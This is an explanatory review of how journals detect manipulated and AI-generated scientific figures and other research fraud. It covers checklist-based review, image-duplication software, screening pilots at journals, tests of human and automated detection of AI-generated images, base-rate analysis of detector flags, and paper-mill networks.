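The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. The evidence on using two searchers is mixed. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. For 50 students, they scattered extra displays through the task. Each of these contained a T, and the students were shown where it was after they answered. The other 52 got their extra displays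 in one block halfway through, also with feedback, and half of those displays contained a T. Both groups found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra displays, with no significant rise in false alarms.

Further experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and only when they closely resembled the real ones. By analogy, a journal could plant known duplications among the figures that its staff screen. This would probably help them find duplications, but it might do little for other kinds of manipulation. Staff might also wrongly flag more figures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier experiment, bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms.

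### What a narrower task can do

Beginners with a checklist can find far more of certain faults than experienced reviewers working in the usual way. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. Chauvin and colleagues asked them to spend no more than 30 minutes on it but did not time them. The manuscripts were the versions first submitted to 24 medical journals.

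The tool breaks eight parts of CONSORT into specific yes-or-no questions. CONSORT is a standard for what a trial report should contain, such as how the researchers randomised participants and what harms occurred. A ninth check compares the main outcome in the manuscript with the one the researchers had entered in a public register. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers provided the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the beginners' assessments with comments from the journals' own reviewers.

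| | Beginner with the tool | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items flagged (sensitivity) | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items left unflagged (specificity) | 61% | 77% |
| Changed main outcomes flagged (sensitivity) | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes left unflagged (specificity) | 77% | 98% |

The journals' reviewers flagged 20% of the incomplete items but also 23% of the complete ones, so their comments gave an editor almost no information about which items were incomplete. Across all nine checks, 39% of the items were faulty, and so were 38% of the items these reviewers flagged, which is no better than picking items at random. Of the items the beginners flagged, 59% were faulty. But the beginners also raised more false alarms that someone would have to deal with, 241 compared with the reviewers' 131.

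Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair comparison. Nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to go through these items, and they had many other things to judge. The beginners had one job and knew they were in a study. On the other hand, each beginner worked alone, while the usual reviews combined comments from 2.5 people on average. We can learn more from the comparison about the two tasks than about the people who did them.

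The tool also worked much better for some questions than for others. When asked whether a manuscript gave its trial registration, the beginners caught 89% of the incomplete entries and wrongly flagged only 5% of the complete ones. For the reporting of harms, they flagged 97% of the incomplete accounts but also 92% of the complete ones, so their flags barely distinguished between the two. Deciding whether harms are adequately reported takes more judgement than checking for a registration number.

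Telling people to look for one kind of fault is not always enough. In another experiment, 260 readers looked for contradictions in the tables and figures of a clinical trial report. They missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, according to NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, so each reader found about two on average. They knew what kind of fault to look for but had no list of specific comparisons to make.

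The check on main outcomes is the closest of these tasks to detecting deception. Researchers who change their main outcome after seeing the results can make a disappointing trial look successful, and the final report may contain no trace of the change. Reviewers can still find it by comparing the report with the register, which the researchers filled in earlier. In 36 of the 119 manuscripts, the main outcome differed from the registered one, and usual review caught four of these differences. The registers were public, so lack of access does not explain why the other 32 were missed. Reviewers given raw data might leave them unopened too, unless someone is specifically assigned to compare them with the paper.

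Searching for contradictions can also reveal signs of problems. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* describes how scientists counted discrepancies in 100 trial reports without knowing which had been retracted. They found 348 in the 50 retracted reports and 131 in the 50 others. But the groups overlapped, since a quarter of the retracted reports had two discrepancies or fewer and a quarter of the unretracted ones had five or more.

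COBPeer's other eight checks only establish whether a report contains the required information. A dishonest author can supply that as easily as an honest one, by describing in full the randomisation, outcomes and harms of an experiment that never took place. Chauvin and colleagues did not test the tool on fabricated trials, so its 86% sensitivity does not show how many of those it would catch.

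## How does image-screening software work, and what does it miss?

A manuscript with 20 image panels contains 190 pairs, more than most reviewers would check, and no reviewer can compare all 20 panels with the millions of images already in print. Publishers increasingly use commercial programs such as Imagetwin and Proofig to make these comparisons. The programs find many duplications that reviewers missed, but they can detect a duplication only if they have both copies.

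### From a PDF to a match

*SILA* (Moreira, Cardenuto and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that first extracts the figures and captions from a PDF and then cuts each figure into its panels. The program recovered only 71% of the 1,876 figures in a test set, and the panels it cut out overlapped poorly with those that people had outlined by hand. It can't match an image that it failed to extract, so users can also upload figures themselves. Bucci's *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* describes a different approach, which turns each page into a single picture and crops the panels from that.

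Next, the program needs a description of each image that stays nearly the same when someone edits the image. Acuna, Brookes and Kording (2018), in *Bioscience-scale automated detection of figure element reuse*, used a standard technique called SIFT, which picks out small, distinctive spots known as keypoints. The researchers found about 1,000 keypoints per image. SIFT describes the pattern of light and dark around each keypoint as a list of numbers, measured relative to the keypoint's size and direction. The numbers change little if someone rotates, resizes or brightens the image. Flipping the image changes them more, so a program must also compare mirror images or use other features.

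The program then looks for pairs of keypoints with similar numbers. Acuna and colleagues accepted a keypoint's closest match only if it differed from the keypoint by at most 60% as much as the second-closest match did. This rule discards keypoints that resemble many others, such as spots in a repetitive texture. Finally, the program groups neighbouring matches and tests whether one combination of shifting, rotating and stretching would place the keypoints in a group on top of their matches. Keypoints in a copied region all move together, so they pass, while chance resemblances usually fail.

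Searching a database makes chance matches a much bigger problem. Imagetwin's database holds about 75 million images, so checking 20 panels against it involves 1.5 billion comparisons. Even if only one comparison in a billion produced a false match, staff would get an average of 1.5 false matches per manuscript. A stricter matching rule reduces false matches but also misses more of the heavily altered copies.

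### When a match is harmless

Many of the image matches that software correctly identifies are legitimate. Acuna and colleagues searched 760,036 open-access articles, comparing only those that shared a first or last author because a full search would have taken too long. They used a second program to remove matches between axis labels, arrows and other non-biological elements. They set it to let through 0.5% of these irrelevant matches, but at that setting it also discarded about 87% of the biological ones. The three researchers then checked a sample of the remaining matches against the captions and articles, and estimated that they would all agree that only 9% were at least suspicious.

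Moreira and colleagues give two examples of harmless matches. Some western blots are naturally symmetrical, so one half matches the other. Microscopy figures often include a "merge" panel that overlays two images of the same cells, so the panel matches both images. A person who understands the experiment can usually dismiss these matches quickly.

The software also finds copies that investigators overlooked. One retraction notice listed eight figures from seven papers that shared content. When Moreira and colleagues ran their program on all 45 figures in those papers, it found the eight and linked ten more to them. At least one of the ten contained a mirror image of part of a listed figure.

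### Fabrications that have no second copy

Software that looks for duplicate images can flag a newly invented figure only by accident. Leaving such accidents aside, the share of fabricated figures it catches is the share that reuse an image it can search, multiplied by the share of those it finds. If half of all fabricated figures reused a searchable image and the software found 90% of them, it would catch 45% of fabricated figures.

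Nobody knows c, and it can't be inferred from retractions. In *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles*, Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha examined 2,078 image-related retractions. Of these, 88% involved duplication and only one was attributed to computer- or AI-generated manipulation. This may reflect what critics can prove, since anyone can see that two panels match.

How much software can find also depends on its database. About 60% of the retractions that Cardenuto and colleagues studied involved reuse between articles, which a program can detect only if it has both articles. Aquarius and colleagues expected Imagetwin's database to lack some of their 608 articles, so the company separately compared those articles with one another. *Serving the scientific community* reports that *FEBS Open Bio* retracted several paper-mill articles, which its in-house image analyst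 had originally missed, after newer software found duplications between papers. But a database of published images does not help if the other copy is in a manuscript under review elsewhere. For this reason, the STM Integrity Hub, a platform shared by publishers, aims to compare submissions across journals.

When the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tried Imagetwin, the software worked on blots, micrographs and photographs but not on graphs or drawings. Proofig AI announces in *Image Integrity Moves Beyond the Life Sciences* that its software can now find reused graphs and charts. That would catch a copied graph, but not a new graph of invented numbers. Bik told Times Higher Education, in *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, that both programs "have trouble" detecting AI-generated images.

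### A year of screening at the American Society for Microbiology

ASM's year-long trial covered accepted manuscripts with suitable images at all 15 of its journals. Staff continued to use older tools to check for splices and uneven enhancement.

| Result | Manuscripts | Share of the 2,627 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Any image concern | 410 | 15.6% |
| Duplication | 248 | 9.4% |
| Unacknowledged splicing | 125 | 4.8% |
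| Uneven enhancement | 37 | 1.4% |
| Acceptance revoked | 6 | 0.2% |

All 410 manuscripts with concerns had already passed peer review.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report a duplication rate of 3.9%, which is 248 divided by all 6,416 manuscripts the society accepted that year, including thousands it did not put through Imagetwin. Their abstract describes this as the rate among screened manuscripts, but that rate is 9.4%.

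Chaturvedi and colleagues compare their 3.9% with the 3.8% that Bik found in 2016 and conclude that duplication has not increased. But Bik's papers all mentioned western blots, so the 9.4% is a fairer comparison. That is more than twice Bik's rate, but it doesn't mean that authors now duplicate images twice as often, because software may find duplications that Bik would have missed by eye. The society also counted control images that authors had deliberately reused without saying so, and about 13 manuscripts with images from earlier publications, which Bik did not look for.

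### How staff checked the flags

An image specialist looked at every pair that Imagetwin flagged, then overlaid the two images in Photoshop using the "Difference" function. This subtracts one image's colours from the other's, so identical areas turn black. Only concerns that passed all three checks went to the society's ethics team, which contacted the authors.

These checks protected authors from false alarms. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report how many flags the staff dismissed, so we can't calculate Imagetwin's positive predictive value from the pilot. We also can't calculate its sensitivity, because they report no separate search for duplications among the unflagged manuscripts.

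Two identical panels with different labels show that something may be wrong, but not which label is correct or what the missing image looked like. The authors' original files can show both. Authors who provided these files or a satisfactory explanation could replace the image or disclose the reuse in the caption.

The ethics team took 12 cases to the journals' editors because the authors gave unsatisfactory explanations or could not produce the original data. The editors asked for new experiments in three cases, let authors use data from replicate experiments in three others, and revoked acceptance in the remaining six. Even if a new experiment shows that a paper's conclusion is right, the original figure could still have been fabricated.

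### Does screening save time?

The society's staff spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving a figure concern before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. A duplication typically required about 14 emails, and the most complicated cases took as many as 42. At 1.5 hours each, the 410 cases would have taken 615 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work.

Chaturvedi and colleagues present the difference between 1.5 and 10 hours as a substantial saving, but a journal spends the 10 hours only if someone reports the problem after publication. Screening therefore saves time on a faulty paper only if the chance of a report exceeds 15%, because 10 hours multiplied by that chance must be more than 1.5 hours. With the average of six hours per published paper that Bik and colleagues reported at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, the chance must exceed 25%.

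Aquarius and colleagues found 243 problematic papers in the brain-injury research they checked, and 231 of them had not been flagged before. A journal would have spent less time on such papers by not screening them. The better argument for screening is that it keeps faulty figures out of print. Screening may become more likely to save journals time as readers start running the same software on published papers.

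### Screening at other journals

*Figure errors, sloppy science, and fraud* (Williams, Casadevall and Jackson, 2019) reports that editors at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) screened 200 papers close to acceptance without duplicate-finding software and found image issues in 55 (27.5%). They considered 49 of these cases minor, such as a reused image without a note in the caption, and four moderate. The journal rejected the other two papers, 1% of those screened. Reviewers had missed the vast majority of the issues. The editors also missed some, and the journal later had to correct two other papers that had passed its screening.

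The same editors compared every blot with its raw image and found issues in 21% of the papers. Often the raw image was missing, or the loading control came from a different gel than the other samples. A duplicate finder would not catch either fault, because neither involves a repeated image.

The American Association for Cancer Research tested Proofig at nine journals from January 2021 to May 2022. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that editors checked 1,367 manuscripts and sent queries about 207. Only 12 of the queries did not involve a real duplication, so about 94% were correct. That rate reflects the software and an editor together, because editors removed false alarms before sending queries. Authors attributed 63% of the duplications to mistakes and 28% to deliberate choices about presentation. Five manuscripts whose authors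 offered no explanation, or said they were still investigating, were withdrawn or rejected.

In a smaller test, five editors checked 27 manuscripts by eye and then again with Proofig. They averaged eight minutes per manuscript by eye and found duplications in three, while with the software they averaged 4.4 minutes and found duplications in eight. The editors had already seen the manuscripts once, which may explain some of the time saved, but probably not most of the extra duplications.

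The *Journal of Cell Biology* revoked about 1% of its acceptances over a dozen years of screening by eye. Mike Rossner, who started the programme, publicised it widely but saw no decline in manipulation. He concludes in *Publishers Should Be Transparent About the Capabilities and Limitations of Software* (2023) and the discussion below it that knowing about the checks did not seem to deter authors.

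More publishers have adopted software since then. *Science* announced in January 2024 that it would run Proofig on revised papers at its six journals, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Science Journals to Investigate Image Fraud with AI Tools*. In *Proofig AI* (2025), the open-access publisher MDPI described introducing the software at selected journals. Proofig AI also lists the JCI and Springer Nature among its users.

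### How many duplications does the software miss?

The biologist Sholto David came close to measuring Imagetwin's sensitivity by checking 715 papers from one journal by eye and then with the software. *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* reports duplications in 115 papers, 41 of which David had missed by eye. His careful search by eye therefore found at most 64% of the papers with duplications. According to The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024), the software found nearly all the cases David had spotted and worked up to three times faster.

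This suggests that Imagetwin is very sensitive to duplications that a person can see, but David's study doesn't count those that both methods missed. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, also object that the same person both did the first search and judged the software's flags. They recommend two independent checkers, with a third to settle disagreements.

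Aquarius and colleagues found some duplications by eye that Imagetwin did not flag. The software could also find nothing in a full PDF but detect a duplication in a single high-resolution image from it, or the reverse. It improved during their project, so they had to scan the same articles several times, and a paper that passes today may be flagged by a later version.

Rossner asked publishers to release the software's sensitivity and false-alarm rates for each type of image and manipulation, so that editors would know where to keep checking by eye. In a comment on the article, Proofig's team supported building a large test set of papers classified by independent experts. A commenter from the STM Integrity Hub favoured some openness but worried that too much detail would help fraudsters. The Hub had published an overview of four programs, based on a self-assessment.

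Researchers have since tested many detection methods on shared sets of images, though most of these methods are not the commercial products. *Rescind* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) used real duplications from published biomedical papers and scored each method by the correlation between its results and the correct answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For content shared between two images, a SIFT-based method scored only 0.14, partly because cells and protein bands naturally resemble one another. The best earlier method scored 0.44, and the paper's own model, Integscan, scored 0.78. Because the score combines missed duplications and false alarms, an editor can't use it to predict how many sound manuscripts the model would flag.

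General-purpose AI models did worse on another test. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on more than 4,000 questions, most of them about images that the researchers had altered themselves. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, at 56%. On duplicated panels, its score fell from 38% to 17% as the number of alterations rose from one to three. A model could recognise a duplication and still lose points for misidentifying how the copy had been altered, such as by rotation or rescaling, so these scores are not detection rates. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026) has separate tasks for detecting, describing and locating reuse.

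Real cases are also an imperfect test of the software. Moreira and colleagues marked the copied regions described in retraction notices and compared them with the regions their program found. The program scored only 0.35 out of 1 on average, partly because the people marking the images had drawn loose boxes around the copies. In one figure, it found every copied band and still scored 0.48. It scored zero when it found copies that the retraction notice had not mentioned.

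*Benchmarking Scientific Image Forgery Detectors* (2022) warns that relying on software with unknown limits could create "a false sense of data integrity". Rossner describes a case in which this nearly happened. An author accused of duplicating an image ran it through an algorithm, which found nothing, and offered the result as a defence. The duplication was obvious by eye, and the editor did not simply accept the defence.

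## Can experts or detectors recognise an AI-generated figure?

Duplicate-finding software has nothing to match a newly generated figure against, so a reviewer or another kind of program has to recognise the fake from the picture alone. In a test from October 2026, 24 experienced researchers did no better than guessing. Radiologists have done better with medical scans, and so have some AI detectors with western blots. But where fakes are rare, most flagged figures will be real unless false alarms are even rarer.

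### A test with 24 reviewers

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) started with 52 authentic images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, and the others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The team used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a version of each image that looked like the original but pointed to a different result. For example, a protein that increased in the real experiment might appear to decrease in the altered version.

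The 24 readers had PhDs and more than five years of research experience, and they regularly peer-reviewed papers. They specialised in urology, oncology or molecular biology and knew these kinds of images well. Luo and colleagues gave them no training in spotting fakes, because journals don't usually train their reviewers either.

On average, the reviewers classified 50.5% of the images correctly. Their sensitivity was 38.5% and their specificity 61.5%, so they flagged altered and real images at the same rate, 38.5%. At that rate, a reviewer who judged all 104 images would flag 20 altered images and 20 real ones. (With equal numbers of each, accuracy would be 50.0%, so the reported averages don't quite match.)

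A flag from these reviewers therefore carried no information. If a check flags the same share s of fake and real images, and the base rate of fakes is b, its positive predictive value is

(s × b) ÷ [s × b + s × (1 − b)] = b.

An editor who knew that 1% of figures were fake would still think so about a figure that one of these reviewers had flagged.

The reviewers differed much more in how readily they called an image fake than in how often they were right. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points for sensitivity but only 7 for accuracy. If each reviewer had judged all 104 images by tossing a coin, the standard deviation for accuracy would have been about 5 points, so it is unlikely that a subgroup could reliably tell fake images from real ones.

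The study's most important limit is that Luo and colleagues discarded failed forgeries and tested only the successful ones. The results therefore can't show how often the model produces a convincing fake. The tested forgeries do resemble what a journal would receive, since a dishonest author would also discard the failures.

The study also covers only two kinds of image, and the reviewers judged them without a manuscript. In a real review, they could have compared a figure with the text and the other results. Luo and colleagues recommend looking for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight, but did not test whether reviewers who do this catch more fakes. But these reviewers had to consider whether each image was fake, which most journal reviewers never do.

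### Why other readers did better

An older experiment found some ability to tell real images from fake ones. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed 816 German undergraduates eight real and eight artificial microscope images of mouse kidney tissue. Students who had never seen such images before classified 54.5% correctly, while those who had, the study's "experts", classified 69.3% correctly.

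Hartung and colleagues counted students who had seen tissue images in their biomedical training as "experts", so the paper's title claims more than the experiment can show. They expected experienced pathologists to do better. Ten of the 526 "experts" classified every image correctly, more than five times as many as would be expected if they all had the same 70% chance of classifying each image correctly. A few people may therefore be much better at this than average.

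The quality of the fakes also mattered. Hartung and colleagues adapted one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion with only three real images and another with 15. Participants recognised fakes from the first version more reliably than real images, but they did worse on fakes from the second. Both versions are old by 2026 standards, so the 69% is best read as how well students did against an early generator.

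Readers do worse when nobody warns them. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues asked 17 radiologists to diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality, without mentioning that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated half of them. When the researchers then asked whether anything seemed unusual, only seven radiologists (41%) said that some images were AI-generated, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After learning about the fakes, the group correctly classified 75% of the images as real or AI-generated. Peer reviewers usually receive no such warning.

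RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that individual radiologists' accuracy in detecting these fake X-rays ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines, but they still showed disease convincingly. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* gives the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy as about 92% for both real and fake X-rays. A radiologist can therefore interpret an X-ray correctly without noticing that it is fake.

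Tordjman told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the radiologists missed one in five of the fake X-rays. Given their overall accuracy of 75%, they would also have wrongly flagged about 30% of the real ones.

Altering a real image seems to produce a more convincing fake than inventing one from scratch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested this with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The models generated some X-rays of diseased chests from a written description alone, and others by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. Four radiologists flagged 56.1% of the fully invented X-rays but only 34.0% of the edited ones. An edited X-ray keeps the real person's anatomy and the original image's grain, so the model has less to get wrong.

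The radiologists did much better when they could compare a fake X-ray with a real one. Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that each radiologist had missed and showed them again, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked the fake in 79% of pairs for the OpenAI model and 84% for the Google model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The fakes evidently contained visible faults, but a reader who sees one image at a time has no real image to compare it with.

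The experiments are easier to compare when false alarms stand beside correct flags.

| Source | Images | Readers | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Edited blots and tumour images | 24 researchers | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Hartung and colleagues | Invented kidney tissue | 290 novices | 55% | 46% |
| Hartung and colleagues | Invented kidney tissue | 526 students with histology experience | 69% | 31% |
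| Wang and colleagues | Invented chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 56% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Edited chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 34% | 8% |

Wang's radiologists caught a smaller share of the edited fakes than Luo's reviewers did, but their flags were far more informative because they seldom flagged a real image. They were more than four times as likely to flag an edited X-ray as they were to flag a real one.

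Several differences could explain why Luo's reviewers had no such success. All of Luo's fakes were edits of real images, which Wang's radiologists found harder to recognise. Luo and colleagues also kept only the successful forgeries, while Wang and colleagues used everything the models produced. The type of image may also matter, because a chest X-ray shows ribs, lungs and blood vessels in an arrangement a radiologist has seen thousands of times, while a cropped blot shows a few dark bands on a pale background. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with the same readers, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

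Results can also vary widely between images in one experiment. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams in which 182 radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of AI-generated scans and 83.4% of real ones. But only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of a head. The study used only 20 fakes, so a few more like that one would have lowered the average noticeably. As in Tordjman's study, experience made no difference, while specialists in the relevant field did slightly better.

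### Detectors and their scores

An AI-image detector is a program that gives each image a score, usually the estimated probability that a generative model made it. The user chooses a cut-off and treats every image above it as suspect. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

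Luo and colleagues ran three commercial detectors on the same 104 images. AI or Not had an AUC of 0.790, Is It AI had 0.733, and Illuminarty had 0.485, no better than chance. The first two did better than the human reviewers, but Luo and colleagues found no cut-off at which an editor could rely on them. The developers had designed all three mainly for everyday pictures, not scientific figures.

An earlier study, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025), tested three free detectors, including two of these. It used 48 blots that ChatGPT generated in May 2024 and 48 real ones from papers published in 2015, before such generators were available. Gosselin cropped each blot to four lanes and counted any score above 50% as a flag, then repeated the test with the same blots cropped to their two middle lanes.

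| Detector | AI blots flagged, four lanes | Real blots flagged, four lanes | AI blots flagged, two lanes | Real blots flagged, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 45.8% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 16.7% |

Illuminarty flagged more than half of the real four-lane blots as AI-generated. Hive Moderation missed most of the fakes, and among two-lane blots it flagged more real ones than fake ones.

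Cropping the images lowered all the scores from the detector Is It AI?, so many more images, both fake and real, fell below its 50% cut-off and passed as real. Its AUC stayed at about 0.90, meaning it was still good at ranking fakes above real blots. An editor who uses a fixed cut-off would therefore get different answers depending on how tightly the authors had cropped their figure.

The same detector's AUC was 0.90 in Gosselin's test but 0.73 in Luo's. The drop may be because newer generators leave fewer traces, but the tests also differed in other ways. Luo's fakes were edits of real images while Gosselin's were wholly invented, Luo's set included tumours as well as blots, and the company may have changed the detector between the tests. Whatever the reason, a detector's result on one set of fakes is a poor guide to its result on another.

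General-purpose AI models also vary in how well they do this. In Tordjman's study, GPT-4o classified 85% of the X-rays correctly when the fakes came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 83% correctly. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, only slightly better than chance. A journal would not usually know which model had made a suspect figure, so it could not choose a checker suited to that model.

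### What a flag means at a base rate of 1%

Half of the blots in Gosselin's test were fake, whereas most figures that journals receive are presumably real. Suppose that a journal checks 10,000 blots, of which 100 are AI-generated, and uses Is It AI? with the sensitivity of 95.8% and specificity of 54.2% that Gosselin measured on four-lane blots. The detector would flag about 96 of the fakes. It would also flag 45.8% of the 9,900 real blots, or about 4,500. The positive predictive value is

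(0.958 × 0.01) ÷ [(0.958 × 0.01) + (0.458 × 0.99)] ≈ 0.02.

Only about 2% of the flagged blots would be fake, so anyone who treated a flag as proof would accuse roughly 47 honest authors for every dishonest one.

The 1% base rate is an assumption, because nobody knows how many published figures are AI-generated. Gosselin also calculated that at a base rate of 0.5%, about 1% of the flags from Is It AI? would be correct, and a smaller share of those from the other two detectors.

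With the lower false-alarm rate from the two-lane blots, the share of flags that were correct would rise to about 7% at a 1% base rate, but the detector would miss 42 of the 100 fakes. Wang's radiologists, with an overall sensitivity of 45.0% and specificity of 92.4%, would do about as well, with around 6% of their flags correct. That assumes they would be equally alert if fakes were rare, whereas four-fifths of the X-rays in their experiment were fake.

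The absence of a flag can be more informative. In the four-lane example, Is It AI? would leave about 5,370 blots unflagged, and only about four of them would be fake. A clean result would therefore lower the probability that a blot is fake from 1% to less than 0.1%. But the probability falls that far only if the detector still catches nearly all fakes, and the AUC in Luo's test suggests that it may miss more of the newer ones.

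Gosselin proposes using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious for another reason, such as an author with several retractions. This raises the proportion of fakes among the images checked. If one in five of the selected blots were fake, only about 34% of the detector's flags would be correct, though an editor might reasonably follow them up with questions.

### The error rates that Proofig states

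Besides its duplicate finder, Proofig offers a detector built for scientific images. Proofig AI's *AI-Generated Image Detection* states that the detector catches 97.68% of AI-generated blots and wrongly flags 0.0020% of real ones, or five out of 250,000. For microscope images, the company says it catches 95.41% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 0.0093% of real ones, or about 19 out of 200,000.

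At these rates, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 fakes among the same 10,000 blots, and it would wrongly flag only about one in every 50,000 real blots. More than 99% of its flags would be correct. The free detector in Gosselin's test had a false-positive rate more than 20,000 times as high.

A detector trained on scientific images should beat one made for everyday pictures, so some of this gap is believable. But the rates come from the vendor, Proofig AI, which does not say how many fakes it used or which generators made them. A detection rate of 97.68% means little for a journal if the fakes came from older models than the ones dishonest authors now use. Bik said that Proofig has trouble with such images but gave no error rates, and the software may have improved since.

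Independent testers would need to run the detector on fakes that the company had never seen, including edited ones, and on real figures, compressed and cropped as journals receive them. Neither Gosselin nor Luo and colleagues tested Proofig. The false-positive rate matters most, because if it were 1% instead of 0.0020%, half of the flags would be wrong when 1% of figures are fake, even with the same high detection rate.

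Proofig AI tells users to treat a flag as a reason to look closer, not as a verdict, and to compare the image with the original raw data.

### The fakes that people have noticed

The best-known AI-generated figure in a journal showed a rat with absurdly large genitals. It was an illustration, not a record of an experiment, so it is better evidence of careless reviewing than of convincing fraud. Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, notes that journals retracted two papers in 2024 because their AI-generated figures contained biologically impossible structures.

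The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a clinical image in April 2026, 11 days after publishing it. The picture showed a measuring tape above black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been exposed to a forest fire. A commenter on PubPeer noticed that the numbers on the tape were out of order. The authors admitted using AI to move the tape but said they had changed nothing clinically important, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026). They have sent the journal their raw images.

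In June 2026, readers found the watermark of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, on a figure in the *Journal of Membrane Science*. *教师论文图片被指有豆包AI水印，兰州大学回应* (李, 2026) places the mark in the figure's lower right corner and adds that the paper was also suspected of reusing images. *Lanzhou University launches investigation into its faculty member's paper* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the journal and Lanzhou University, where the first author works, both opened investigations. A watermark shows that someone used the chatbot, but not whether it invented the data or only redrew a genuine graph.

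In all these cases, a person who looked carefully could find a sign of AI in the picture that a competent forger would have removed. In the retracted clinical image, a commenter noticed the disordered numbers on the tape. One author told Retraction Watch that it would have been "very easy" to correct them with AI.

Exposed cases overrepresent crude fakes, which are easier to spot. Suppose that journals have published 1,000 AI-generated figures, 100 of them crude and 900 convincing, and that readers expose half of the crude ones but only 1% of the convincing ones. They would expose 50 crude fakes and nine convincing ones, so crude fakes would make up about 85% of known cases but only 10% of all fakes.

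Li thinks the known cases are "likely just the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible, but we can't tell from the known cases how many others there are. If journals had published the same 100 crude fakes and no convincing ones, readers would have exposed 50 cases instead of 59, and the public record would look much the same.

Sometimes an investigation begins with a different part of the paper, so the quality of the figure matters less. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain after finding it couldn't verify the references, many of which an AI tool had invented. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the retraction notice also objected to the first figure, which the authors had generated with AI against the journal's rules. This figure did not show experimental data either. But if journals found many AI-generated figures through faults elsewhere in the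 papers, those figures would better indicate how convincing undetected fakes are than figures that readers recognised by eye.

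## What happens when fabrication is organised and correction lags?

Peer reviewers judge one manuscript at a time, but paper mills produce manuscripts in batches, and the signs of mass production often appear only when someone compares many papers. A mill may also have an editor's help, in which case the quality of the reviewers hardly matters. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, found evidence of both. They combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill articles into a collection of 32,786. Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of the 29,956 articles the team could find in OpenAlex, a large open index of research.

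These articles are only suspected of being fraudulent. The experts mostly looked for unexpected similarities between articles, and they have no agreed definition of a paper mill. But paper mills advertise quite openly. *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 paper-mill advertisements with 51,812 dated prices.

### Batches that appear only in comparison

Richardson and colleagues collected PubPeer comments that reported the same image in two articles, and drew a network in which each shared image links two articles. They kept only groups of at least 30 connected articles. They also checked five random links in each group and dropped the group if any of the five was not a duplication between articles. This left 20 groups, with 2,213 articles and 4,188 links in total. The largest group contained 622 articles.

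A reviewer who received one of these manuscripts might have found nothing wrong with it, because the same image can appear in 30 papers but only once in each. Duplicate-finding software could also have missed the match if the other manuscripts were still under review.

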